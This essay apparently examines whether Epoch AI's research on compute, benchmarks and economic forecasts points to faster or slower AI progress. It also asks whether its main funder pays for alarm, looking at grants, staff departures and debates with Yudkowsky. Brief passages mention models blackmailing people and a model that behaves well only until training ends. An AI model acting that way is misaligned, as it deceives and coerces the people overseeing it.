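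Outside economists were divided. In a review that Epoch AI published, Ben Golub called GATE a "rich analytical framework" and expected it to have a real impact. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts of an economics podcast said the 23% forecast had them "practically falling out of our chairs". Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not the organisation's forecasts. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists fitting the model to real-world data as work still to do.

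Erdil started the GATE project and built its first version, and a month after its release he published his case for multi-decade timelines. GATE's results and his forecast differ because they start from different levels of AI investment. GATE's planner immediately moves a fifth or more of the world's output into AI, so automation follows within years. Erdil expected it to take decades because he started from what companies were actually spending.

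## Adding up the findings: which way does Epoch lean?

Epoch's net direction is whether its findings, taken together, point to faster or slower progress than a stated baseline. This is a fairer test of its leaning than any single publication, since quoting only GATE can make Epoch look alarming and quoting only Erdil's essay can make it look reassuring.

### How to sort the findings

Readers can repeat or challenge this procedure:

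1. Choose the outputs by a rule, before considering which way they point.
2. Drop any that make no claim about the pace of AI progress, the inputs behind it or its effect on the economy.
3. Name a baseline, which should be a forecast that real people hold.
4. Suppose each output was true on the day it came out. If that gives somebody who holds the baseline a reason to expect slower progress, mark it "slower". If it gives them a reason to expect faster progress, mark it "faster". Otherwise mark it "neither".
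5. Note what kind of claim it is, and keep signed opinion apart from formal work.

Epoch has made part of the choice itself. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) picks out five Data Insights and five signed essays by page views. Half of them make no claim about pace. They cover the price of using models, models that run on home computers, how OpenAI divided its computing power, the electricity ChatGPT uses and the design of a DeepSeek model. (Two of these do bear on fears about AI. One suggests that whatever the best models can do will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. The other found that an average ChatGPT query took less energy than running a lightbulb for five minutes.)

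The remaining five are about the growth of Nvidia's installed computing power, the jumps in ability that came with GPT-4 and GPT-5, how far reasoning models can scale, how large a national AI project could get, and where AI's economic value will come from. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI also highlighted four projects that bear on the pace of progress: the capabilities index, FrontierMath Tier 4, GATE and *AI in 2030*.

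Those lists cover only 2025, and they omit Erdil's essay. The table therefore adds seven works from other years or from the debate about a slowdown. One is Epoch AI's 2023 *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates how much training compute transformative AI would need and projects when developers could afford it. Its default settings give a high chance of transformative AI by the 2050s. The selection of these seven works follows no rule of Epoch's and deliberately includes its best-known arguments for slower progress, so it probably makes Epoch look more cautious than it is.

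For company leaders, the baseline is their forecasts from early 2025. Amodei expected powerful AI in two to three years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had moved from "as soon as 10 years" to "probably three to five years away" within a few months, according to *The case for AGI by 2030*. Together, these forecasts imply a date between 2027 and 2030. Economists have no agreed forecast, so Acemoglu's estimate of one job in ten within a decade serves as their baseline. He is more sceptical than many of his colleagues, and a more optimistic economist would be surprised by fewer of Epoch's findings.

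| Output | Form | Claim about | Against company leaders | Against economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) | Formal | Input | Slower | Neither |
| *Direct Approach* (2023) | Formal | Timeline | Slower | Faster |
| *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) | Formal | Input | Neither | Faster |
| GATE (2025) | Formal | Economy | Faster | Faster |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | Formal | Test result | Slower | Neither |
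| *AI in 2030* (2025) | Formal | Rate | Neither | Faster |
| Capabilities index: progress nearly twice as fast (2025) | Formal | Rate | Neither | Faster |
| Nvidia computing power doubles every 10 months (2025) | Formal | Input | Neither | Faster |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both major leaps (2025) | Formal | Rate | Neither | Faster |
| *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) | Formal | Test result | Slower | Neither |
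| *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) | Signed | Rate | Slower | Neither |
| *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) | Signed | Input | Neither | Neither |
| *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) | Signed | Economy | Slower | Faster |
| *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) | Signed | Timeline | Slower | Faster |
| *Compute scaling will slow down* (2025) | Signed | Input | Slower | Faster |
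| *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) | Signed | Input | Neither | Faster |

Compared with the company leaders' views, eight of the sixteen outputs point to slower progress, one to faster and seven to neither. Compared with the economists' views, eleven point to faster progress, none to slower and five to neither.

Four outputs change from slower to faster when the baseline changes: the Direct Approach model, Erdil's essay, the essay on lead times and the one on broad automation. The lead-times essay, for example, moves the projected date of a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. That is later than the head of an AI company would hope, but an economist who expects AI to displace one job in ten might be surprised that anyone would build one at all. Six more outputs change from neither to faster. They mostly measure or project growth that company leaders already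 expected.

Epoch's signed essays are more cautious than its formal work. Four of the six essays point to slower progress than the leaders expected, compared with four of the ten formal outputs. The choice of outputs affects the count even more. Three of the nine outputs from Epoch's own lists point to slower progress than the leaders expected, compared with five of the seven additions.

A second sample, the latest ten items Epoch AI had published by November 18, 2026, removes this element of choice. Four of the ten include a claim about pace. One found that no tested model met Epoch's standard for employees, which points to slower progress than the leaders expected. The other three found rapid growth in the capacity to run AI agents, in Anthropic's spending on compute, and in shipments of Google-designed chips, whose combined computing power doubled in one quarter. The leaders would have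 expected such growth, but it is well above the economists' baseline.

### Cases that are hard to mark

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits on training compute and found none likely to stop the trend before 2030. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *AI in 2030*. Both papers count as faster compared with the economists' expectations, but as neither faster nor tempering compared with those of the leaders, who had already assumed the trend would last until then. The first paper would look tempering only to a reader who sorted it by its topic rather than its finding.

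The essay on a national AI project found that the United States could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch had already concluded in a 2024 report that a run of that size would be feasible by 2030. A government might do this sooner, but only if it spent on the scale of the Apollo programme, so this essay counts as leaning neither way under both baselines.

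Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 went out of date quickly. In January 2026 Epoch AI still described the benchmark as "largely unsaturated", because the models it had tested had together solved only 17 of the 48 private problems. Eight months later OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the corrected version. The low scores at launch gave leaders a reason to expect slower progress, but later scores showed that AI was improving quickly at mathematics. Epoch's finding that AI cannot yet automate AI research could become outdated in the same way.

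A finding can also describe a slowdown without being tempering. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's internal forecasts imply that its computing capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year until 2027, down from threefold in the two years before. Growth would still be very fast, and the leaders' forecasts don't depend on the difference.

Other readers might count the acceleration in the capabilities index as faster than the leaders expected, and perhaps the leap to GPT-5 too. Counting both would make the tally eight slower to three faster. Even if they changed all seven "neither" marks in that column to "faster", the two counts would only be equal.

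### Who uses Epoch's work, and for what

Simply counting the findings gives a little-remembered essay the same weight as a finding that shapes other people's forecasts. Sevilla has said that two of the best-known forecasts of very rapid progress depend heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both. One is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The other is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI becomes far better than people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027.

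Aschenbrenner's main argument uses Epoch's numbers. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he cites Epoch's estimates of the compute used to train GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, along with a longer-term trend of training compute growing about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. Epoch's studies of image and language models had found that algorithms improve at a similar rate. Multiplying the two rates gives tenfold growth a year in what he calls effective compute, or 10,000-fold in four years.

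He then goes further than Epoch's trends. He expects about 100,000-fold growth, partly because he thinks companies may build larger clusters than the trend implies. He also assumes this growth will bring another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. He therefore calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He writes that "it just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", but the graph shows compute, and he added the comparison with schoolchildren himself.

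He also treats the shortage of text as a risk that could make progress plateau, but he thinks companies will probably find a way round it. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes a paper Epoch released soon afterwards as broadly agreeing with him. So even Epoch's best-known finding that points to slower progress is compatible with a forecast of AGI by 2027.

*AI 2027* depends on Epoch mostly for hardware. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) extends Epoch's finding that chips become 1.35 times more efficient each year. Dean estimates from the supply of memory and packaging that chip production will grow 1.65-fold a year. Together, these would increase the world's stock about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean also checked his estimates of which companies owned the chips against ranges in Epoch's 2024 report. He forecast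 18 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch counted more than 15 million in January 2026.

The most dramatic parts of the scenario come from sources other than Epoch. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when a superhuman programmer will arrive mainly from METR's time horizons and its test of research engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, borrow a model of the research process from an Epoch report, but they use surveys and their own estimates to put the resulting speed-up at fivefold for a superhuman programmer and 25-fold for a superhuman researcher. They later added a warning that the forecast relies "substantially on intuitive judgment". Sevilla is right that the scenario uses Epoch's work, but removing that work would change the scenario's chip supply more than its intelligence explosion in 2027.

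The AI Futures Project has since also used Epoch's index, which in one case led it to forecast slower progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) starts from surveys in which Anthropic's staff first said AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding, then seven months later said four times as fast. The gain above normal speed had grown from 0.25 to 3, so it had doubled about every two months. But the newest model, Mythos, was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the index, so the project's forecasters treated part of the gain as temporary and lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. *AI Futures Model* (2025) also discusses GATE as one of the forerunners of the project's own model.

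Epoch's work also reaches more cautious readers. Epoch lists mentions by the Federal Reserve, the Financial Times and the International Energy Agency. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said in a testimonial that Epoch is "highly trusted by all camps", at least in Washington. But Epoch chose the testimonials and examples, and none comes from a prominent sceptic of rapid AI progress. Epoch's finding about the text shortage, which the press covered, is the clearest case of a finding that tempers expectations and reached a wide audience.

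Weighting the findings by influence therefore makes Epoch's measurements of compute and algorithms count more and its essays count less. The measurements suggest faster progress than economists expect, but company leaders already assume them. With this weighting, Epoch looks neither more nor less cautious than the leaders.

### Did Epoch's forecasts miss in the same direction?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record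 of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment. That result is the closest his scoring comes to testing the economists' baseline.

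Todd's scores depend partly on Epoch's work, since he uses FrontierMath, Epoch's revenue data and its finding that progress sped up in 2024. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the results suit his case, although he admits several of his forecasts were too slow.

A survey of people who already expected rapid progress gave a more mixed result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on METR's research-engineering test and on FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were too high on a coding benchmark and too low on a cybersecurity one. The largest error was on revenue. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to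 reach $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Forecasters with longer timelines predicted the benchmarks about as well as those with shorter ones. The post explains why using the example of Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. They disagree less about how quickly benchmark scores will rise than about how much the scores reveal about the path to human-level AI. So accurate benchmark forecasts can't show whether Erdil's timeline is right.

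*AI 2027* itself predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress that year went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

Epoch's own predictions missed in both directions:

| What Epoch projected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text runs out around 2024 (2022) | Developers found enough | Too slow |
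| AI companies' revenue triples each year (2025) | It grew 4.7-fold in 2025 | Too slow |
| Gains from reasoning models could soon slow (2025) | No sign of it by November 2026 | Too slow so far |
| Computing power of chips sold grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year (2024) | About 2.5-fold | None |
| Largest training run grows about fourfold a year (2025) | No known run has beaten the record of July 2025 | Too fast |
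| About 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2027 (2025) | Most Claude models of 2026 were below that level | Probably too fast |
| The world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 (GATE's default settings) | Under $1 trillion | Too fast |

Epoch AI projected the figure of 30 models by extrapolating the trends in its data on notable models. The first model in that data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, had come out only in February 2025. GATE's figure deserves less weight than the others because Epoch says the GATE model is not a forecast.

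Epoch tended to overestimate how much computing power companies would put into each model, and to underestimate the resulting abilities and revenue. Most of the people Todd scored also underestimated abilities and revenue. Epoch overestimated compute probably because better algorithms and reinforcement learning made larger training runs less necessary. Its forecast about text doesn't fit this pattern, since Epoch underestimated an input there.

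### How much the weighting matters

Later events have made three of the sixteen outputs out of date: the low scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the warning about reasoning models and GATE's default results. Of the other thirteen, six point to slower progress than the leaders expected, and none to faster. Ten of the thirteen point to faster progress than the economists expected, and none to slower.

Of those six, only the test of AI research is about something that has already happened. Most of the others are forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known, such as a shortage of text between 2026 and 2032, a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 and the automation of remote work around 2045. If they prove as inaccurate as the warning about reasoning models has so far, Epoch will have been too cautious compared with the company leaders.

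Under every weighting, Epoch predicts faster progress than the economists' baseline. The comparison with company leaders is less certain. When all sixteen outputs count equally, Epoch is clearly more cautious than they are. But of the nine outputs from its own lists, only three count as slower and one as faster, and a reader who also counted the acceleration, the leap to GPT-5 and *AI in 2030* as faster would reverse that result.

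## Does Epoch's record show that its funder does not buy alarm?

A defender of Coefficient Giving could use Epoch's record to answer the charge that the funder pays for alarm:

1. If the funder paid for alarm, grantees whose work tempers it would lose their support.
2. Epoch depends on this funder.
3. Epoch has published findings that temper expectations of rapid progress.
4. The funder knew about those findings and kept paying.
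5. So the funder does not simply pay for alarm.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, but the word "simply" makes it modest. It means only that the funder does not reward frightening results and punish reassuring ones. The funder could still give money mainly to people who already share its worries, which is the more serious version of the charge.

Epoch's dependence on Coefficient Giving is easy to confirm, since the funder's grants made up about 83% of the money Epoch raised in 2025. Epoch has also published findings that are moderate, at least compared with what the heads of AI companies expect. The premises about how the funder behaves are harder to establish.

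### Why a buyer of alarm might keep Epoch

A funder that wanted to spread alarm would have reasons to keep funding a group like Epoch. Officials and journalists trust Epoch's numbers partly because they don't all support the same conclusion, and that trust helps anyone who cites them in a warning. Funding Epoch is also cheap. By April 2025 the funder had given it about $21.8 million, roughly 2% of the $1 billion or more that Weiss-Blatt says a few donors had spent on AI risk.

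A funder that plans with Epoch's forecasts would want them to be right even if it exaggerated in public, just as a company that exaggerates in its advertising still wants accurate sales figures.

Continued funding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a funder that wanted alarm would drop a group like Epoch half the time, while a funder that wanted accuracy would drop it one time in ten. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the funding continue, raise the chance that the funder wants accuracy from 50% to about 64%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would change the estimate only modestly.

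The funder does have preferences about whom it supports. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its grants on AI governance, confirmed in late 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right donor for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, though he said his team looked for other donors for such work. Critics who worry more about AI than the funder does have complained for years that it avoids anyone who might embarrass it. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong forum discussion, recalled a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), probably the most alarmed organisation in the field. According to the commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote that any sum from $0.5 million to $1.5 million was defensible, and chose the lowest because of the signal it would send.

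If that is right, the funder was not buying as much alarm as it could, but it was letting appearances affect its grants, and other considerations may affect them too.

### What the dates show

The premise that the funder knew and kept paying depends on the order of events. These are the grants that followed three episodes that might have tested its patience, using the dates given by Epoch AI:

| Episode | Date | Next grants |
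|---|---|---|
| Epoch forecasts that good training text may soon run out | November 2022 | $188,558 in February 2023, $6.9 million in April 2023 |
| OpenAI's undisclosed role in FrontierMath comes out | January 2025 | $70,000 in March 2025, to improve FrontierMath |
| Epoch publishes Erdil's essay on multi-decade timelines, and three employees leave to automate work | April 2025 | $2.7 million in March 2026, $600,000 in July 2026, $22.7 million in October 2026 |

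Epoch also dates an $8.5 million grant to April 2025. Assessing a request of that size takes time, so the funder had almost certainly decided before it could react to the essay or the departures. The $4.1 million grant, which Epoch dates to 2024 and the funder to February 2025, was too early on either date to be a response to them.

The 2022 forecast is a weak test because the funder had little reason to object to it. Even Epoch's staff thought a lack of data was unlikely to slow AI much.

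The October 2026 grant is much better evidence. It came eighteen months after the essay and the departures of Erdil and his two colleagues, and was almost as large as all the funder's earlier grants to Epoch combined. The funder might have been paying for a changed organisation, because those three were gone and some of Epoch's most prominent later findings were that AI was improving faster and getting cheaper. But Epoch still had the same director and had kept publishing work that tempered alarm, including the essay on lead times.

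The funder almost certainly knew all of this. It had worked with Epoch since Epoch's early days, and Tom Davidson, who wrote the *Takeoff speeds report* at Open Philanthropy, sits on Epoch's board. In the acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch for programming the report's model, and Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu for feedback.

Nobody outside Open Philanthropy knows why it kept funding Epoch. Its published reasons for the first two general grants are only a few sentences long. In 2022 it described Epoch as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI. In 2023 it added that the research helps people understand the pace of progress and its economic effects. Neither statement mentions a finding, so both are consistent with a funder that didn't care what Epoch found and with one that cared but preferred not to say so.

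### Three employees leave to automate work

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers can use to teach their models to do people's jobs. Its announced goal was "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. The founders expected this to bring abundance and much higher living standards.

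All three had shaped Epoch's best-known work. Besiroglu co-wrote the forecast about training text, and he and Erdil wrote the review of explosive growth. Erdil's long timeline was consistent with his new job. He thought AI's greatest weakness was its inability to carry out and adapt plans, and Mechanize set out to sell a way to fix that.

Many effective altruists were angry. They argued that donations meant to reduce the risks of AI had paid for skills and knowledge that Mechanize's three founders were now using to speed AI up. Some asked whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks, and one critic raised the question of a refund. In early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to fund itself until September 2025, so after its own outlook changed, it might still have spent donations from people worried about safety. Epoch publicly wished the founders luck, which some took as an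 endorsement.

Others replied that Epoch had never been a safety group, that it existed to find out what was happening in AI, and that its donors had received the forecasts they paid for. Barnett had publicly argued against the usual case for AI risk for years, so a funder that wanted its grantees' staff to share its worries could have checked whether they did. The critics could fairly answer part of this by noting that Epoch had raised money and recruited on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers could easily assume that it shared the movement's aims.

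David Sacks says the funder's money turns people against AI, but these critics made almost the reverse complaint, that it had paid for acceleration. Three senior people who doubted the case for AI doom had drawn their salaries largely from a budget for reducing AI risk, so the funder's money does not reach only people who accept that case. The funder may have overlooked their views, so its decision to keep supporting Epoch afterwards is better evidence of what it wanted.

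Seven months later, the founders set out their doubts in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced creatures with tastes nobody could have predicted, and conclude that a superintelligent AI would have alien goals and kill everyone in pursuing them.

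The essay makes three main objections to the book. First, the book offers almost no evidence from real models, and the bad behaviour it does cite, such as blackmail and antisemitism, looks human rather than alien. Second, its comparison between evolution and training fails, because evolution can act only through genes, while training adjusts every parameter of a model directly, which gives developers far more control. Third, AI will pass through many levels of power between harmless and unstoppable, so engineers can find and fix problems along the way, as they did with cars and planes.

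The last objection depends on the problems of weaker systems resembling those of stronger ones. One reader answered that some dangers, such as a model that behaves well only until its training ends, might not appear until models are very capable.

The essay bears directly on how dangerous AI is, so the argument for the funder's independence would be much stronger if Epoch had published it and kept its funding. But by then Barnett and colleagues were writing on their own company's website and had a business to defend.

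### Sevilla's doubts about AI risk

Sevilla stayed at Epoch, and his views changed in a similar direction. In October 2024 he said on episode 37 of AXRP, a podcast about existential risk, that he had started Epoch out of frustration that nobody was systematically tracking the trends behind AI. The host asked whether Epoch's research might speed AI up. Sevilla said it might to an extent, but he thought AI companies already knew much of what Epoch found, and that the research would leave the public better prepared.

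He could not decide whether AI should go faster or slower, and said, "Right now I'm just very confused." Some days he thought society would benefit from more time, and other days he thought it should take the risk and go a bit faster. He thought governments were handling the short-term risks fairly sensibly.

By the time of the Mechanize dispute, his views had shifted further. He wrote that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and that as he learned more he had "become more skeptical of AI Risk". On balance, he now supported faster development. He was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI, but he was worried about concentration of power and people gradually losing influence over their own affairs.

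Part of his reasoning was personal, and he called it selfish. He wrote that it might matter a great deal to some of his older relatives whether AI transformed the economy in ten years or in twenty. Using hypothetical percentages, he said he would reject a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk that AI is bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it made the risk a hundred times smaller. Some critics said that a person in his job should give strangers' interests the same weight as his family's. Others pointed out that he was really comparing people alive today with people in the future, and that plenty of effective altruists also put the living first.

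Sevilla stressed that these views were his own. He wrote that Epoch's staff disagree with one another and that this helps them work out what will happen. Epoch officially takes no side. It acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, but says it chooses them to improve public understanding.

Sevilla's statements are probably the best evidence in the funder's favour. The funder has an AI programme because it considers the risks severe. Sevilla said in public that he had become more sceptical of those risks and wanted AI to go faster, and the funder later gave Epoch its largest grant. A funder that insisted on alarm would have had an obvious reason to stop funding Epoch. But the funder was paying for measurements, and Sevilla had promised to keep such opinions out of them.

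### Did long timelines suit the funder?

The argument also assumes that the funder did not want to hear that progress would be slow. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, says that for years a forecast of slow progress was exactly what the funder wanted to hear.

Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 20, 2025) set out the charge and asked for evidence against it. He claimed that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Open Philanthropy expected AGI to take 30 years or more and put the chance of ruin below 10%. His main examples were two reports by its staff. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much training compute transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Joe Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at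 about 5%. Yudkowsky believes these views controlled the funder's grants and crowded out better ones.

If he is right, some of Epoch's caution did not challenge its funder's views. The default settings of Epoch's Direct Approach model give a high chance of transformative AI by the 2050s, close to Cotra's date. Erdil's estimate for the automation of remote work is slightly earlier, about 2045. But the milestones differ. Cotra meant AI that could raise the world's economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, while Erdil did not expect even 5% growth until around 2060, so he probably expected her milestone later than she did.

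In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that the organisation's views around 2020 came to roughly 30 years and 10%. But he thought those beliefs hardly affected its technical grants, because donors and researchers tend to plan for the scenarios they can still influence, which are the ones where AI comes soon. Another commenter thought that most of the funder's safety money was aimed at such scenarios. He cited a 2016 article by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that he would have given AI a lower priority if he had not seen at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

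Other replies disputed what people had believed. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, told Yudkowsky that people around the funder had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. In 2017, Toby Ord, another co-founder, had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their median dates. Their answers ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. These answers are good evidence of what people at Oxford believed, but not of what the people who controlled the money believed.

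Barnett defended the 2050 forecast itself. He wrote that nobody has yet shown it to be wrong, because Cotra's definition of transformative AI is so demanding, and that his own median for the same milestone is about 2045.

Open Philanthropy also published work that pointed the other way. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* covers his research there on how quickly AI might pass human level, which implied shorter timelines than Cotra's. According to someone who helped build the model, a working version existed by December 2021. So although the report came out two months after ChatGPT, the funder does not seem to have waited until such views were respectable before supporting the work.

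Yudkowsky suspects that grantees tell a funder what it wants to hear because they know who pays them. But the Open Philanthropy employee who most frustrated one grantee refused to give an opinion when asked, so that the funder's researchers would not copy it. Professional forecasters also didn't tell the funder what it wanted to hear. Cotra had predicted that companies would be spending $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, but in 2022 a panel of superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million.

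Yudkowsky replied that a funder can welcome disagreement as long as it is comfortable. His example was a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. He said all the money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. He meant this as a criticism, but if his account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge, because the funder was rewarding arguments that it should worry less.

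Published reports may also make the funder look calmer than its staff were. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlhauser (lukeprog) replied to Yudkowsky that the organisation had no single view. He said his own view since 2010 had been a version of Yudkowsky's warning about building superintelligence. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this quiet. They feared that other groups would hear that AI was important and miss the part about danger.

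Together, the replies show that Yudkowsky's picture is too simple, but they do not refute his central point about the published forecasts. In 2022 and 2023, a finding that AI might slow down would not have troubled Open Philanthropy much. By 2025, after ChatGPT and its successors, many people expected advanced AI sooner than they had before, and Erdil's essay was probably less welcome. It is unclear how much less, because nobody has published what the funder's staff expected by then.

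### Slow progress can still be alarming

Even a finding that the funder disliked would be weak evidence about whether it buys alarm if the finding concerned only the pace of AI. Yudkowsky thought the 5% estimate in Carlsmith's report was absurdly low, for example, but most people would be horrified by a one in twenty chance of an existential catastrophe. A funder could therefore publish long timelines and modest percentages and still frighten the public.

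Epoch rarely studies AI's dangers directly. The clearest exception is a June 2026 essay in its newsletter, which examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and concluded that the abilities were real. The essay was careful and may well be right, but it is the newsletter's only prominent examination of an alarm, and it largely supported that alarm. Epoch has not yet published formal research that found a major AI danger to be small, so nobody knows how its funder would respond.

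### Who chooses the questions

A funder can influence which questions researchers study without changing their results. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* describes the work it funded in February 2023 as "worldview investigations". Open Philanthropy used the same name for its in-house research on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Epoch was therefore being paid to work on its funder's own questions, and the GATE model later drew on the funder's reports.

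In 2024 Sevilla told AXRP that Epoch was constantly thinking about when AI would reach different levels of automation and how fast the transition would be. Anyone asking this assumes that a transition is coming, whether the answer is five years or thirty. AlgorithmWatch complains that this school of thought draws attention away from harms people already suffer, and that complaint applies to Epoch whether it finds fast or slow progress.

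The grants leave Epoch fairly free. About 92% of the funder's money came as general support, which Epoch can spend as it likes, and less than $4 million was tied to particular projects. Sevilla was already asking these questions before the first grant, since Epoch grew out of a volunteer project. Most likely the funder found people who already shared its interests and helped them do much more. Philanthropy ordinarily works this way, and it can fill a field with like-minded people.

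### Other pressures, and other grantees

Epoch's clients and investments give it commercial reasons to make AI look capable, yet it has published low scores for OpenAI's and xAI's models and an essay predicting that growth in computing power will slow. This suggests, to Epoch's credit, that it resists outside pressure, but it isn't evidence of its main donor's intentions, because a biased funder can support an honest researcher. Income from clients may also have made it easier for Epoch to risk displeasing the funder, at least in 2024, when the funder supplied a smaller share of what Epoch raised.

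Epoch is also only one grantee, and an unusual one because it produces measurements, which are harder to slant than commentary or policy advice. The charge is mostly about fellowships, journalism and advocacy, where a funder's choice of people matters more. Muehlhauser says the funder has supported hundreds of people who disagree with it on fundamental points, including some who doubt that AI poses any catastrophic risk. If he is right, that is far better evidence about the whole portfolio than Epoch's record is. But he gave only a few examples, and the number means little without knowing how many grants went to people who agree with the funder.

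Some of the funder's critics in the AI safety field say that people in its circle feel pressure to check with others before they speak, and that it tried to restrain inexperienced campaigners who wanted to warn politicians bluntly about AI. These are anecdotes from people with grievances, but they suggest the funder was more anxious to avoid embarrassment than to spread alarm.

### What would tell the explanations apart

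The public evidence fits at least three explanations. The funder may pay for alarming results, it may pick people and questions that suit its outlook, or it may just want good measurements. Private records could separate them:

| Evidence | Pays for alarming results | Picks people and questions | Wants good measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applications | Good proposals fail if the results might reassure people | Sceptics of AI risk fail, or never apply | Refusals depend on quality and cost |
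| Internal reasons for grants | They praise or regret the direction of findings | They stress shared aims and outlook | They stress accuracy and usefulness |
| Comments on drafts | They ask authors to tone down reassuring conclusions | They suggest topics and framing | They correct errors in both directions |
| Response to an unwelcome result | Less money | The same money, if the topic still suits | The same money |

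Refused applications would be the most informative evidence, because a list of grants doesn't include the applicants the funder turned away. They would need careful reading, since the funder rejects the vast majority of proposals, and for many reasons. A fair comparison would measure how often sceptical and worried applicants of similar quality received funding.

Comments on drafts would be easier to release. Epoch could publish whatever the funder's staff wrote about Erdil's essay before it was published, or confirm that the staff never saw it. The internal case for the October 2026 grant would also help, especially if it covers the departures or Sevilla's opinions.

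Outsiders can already test whether money biased Epoch's results towards alarm by checking whether its forecasts overestimated progress more often than they underestimated it. So far its errors have gone in both directions. That makes the first explanation unlikely for Epoch, but it doesn't show which of the other two is right, because a group that the funder chose for its outlook could still forecast accurately.
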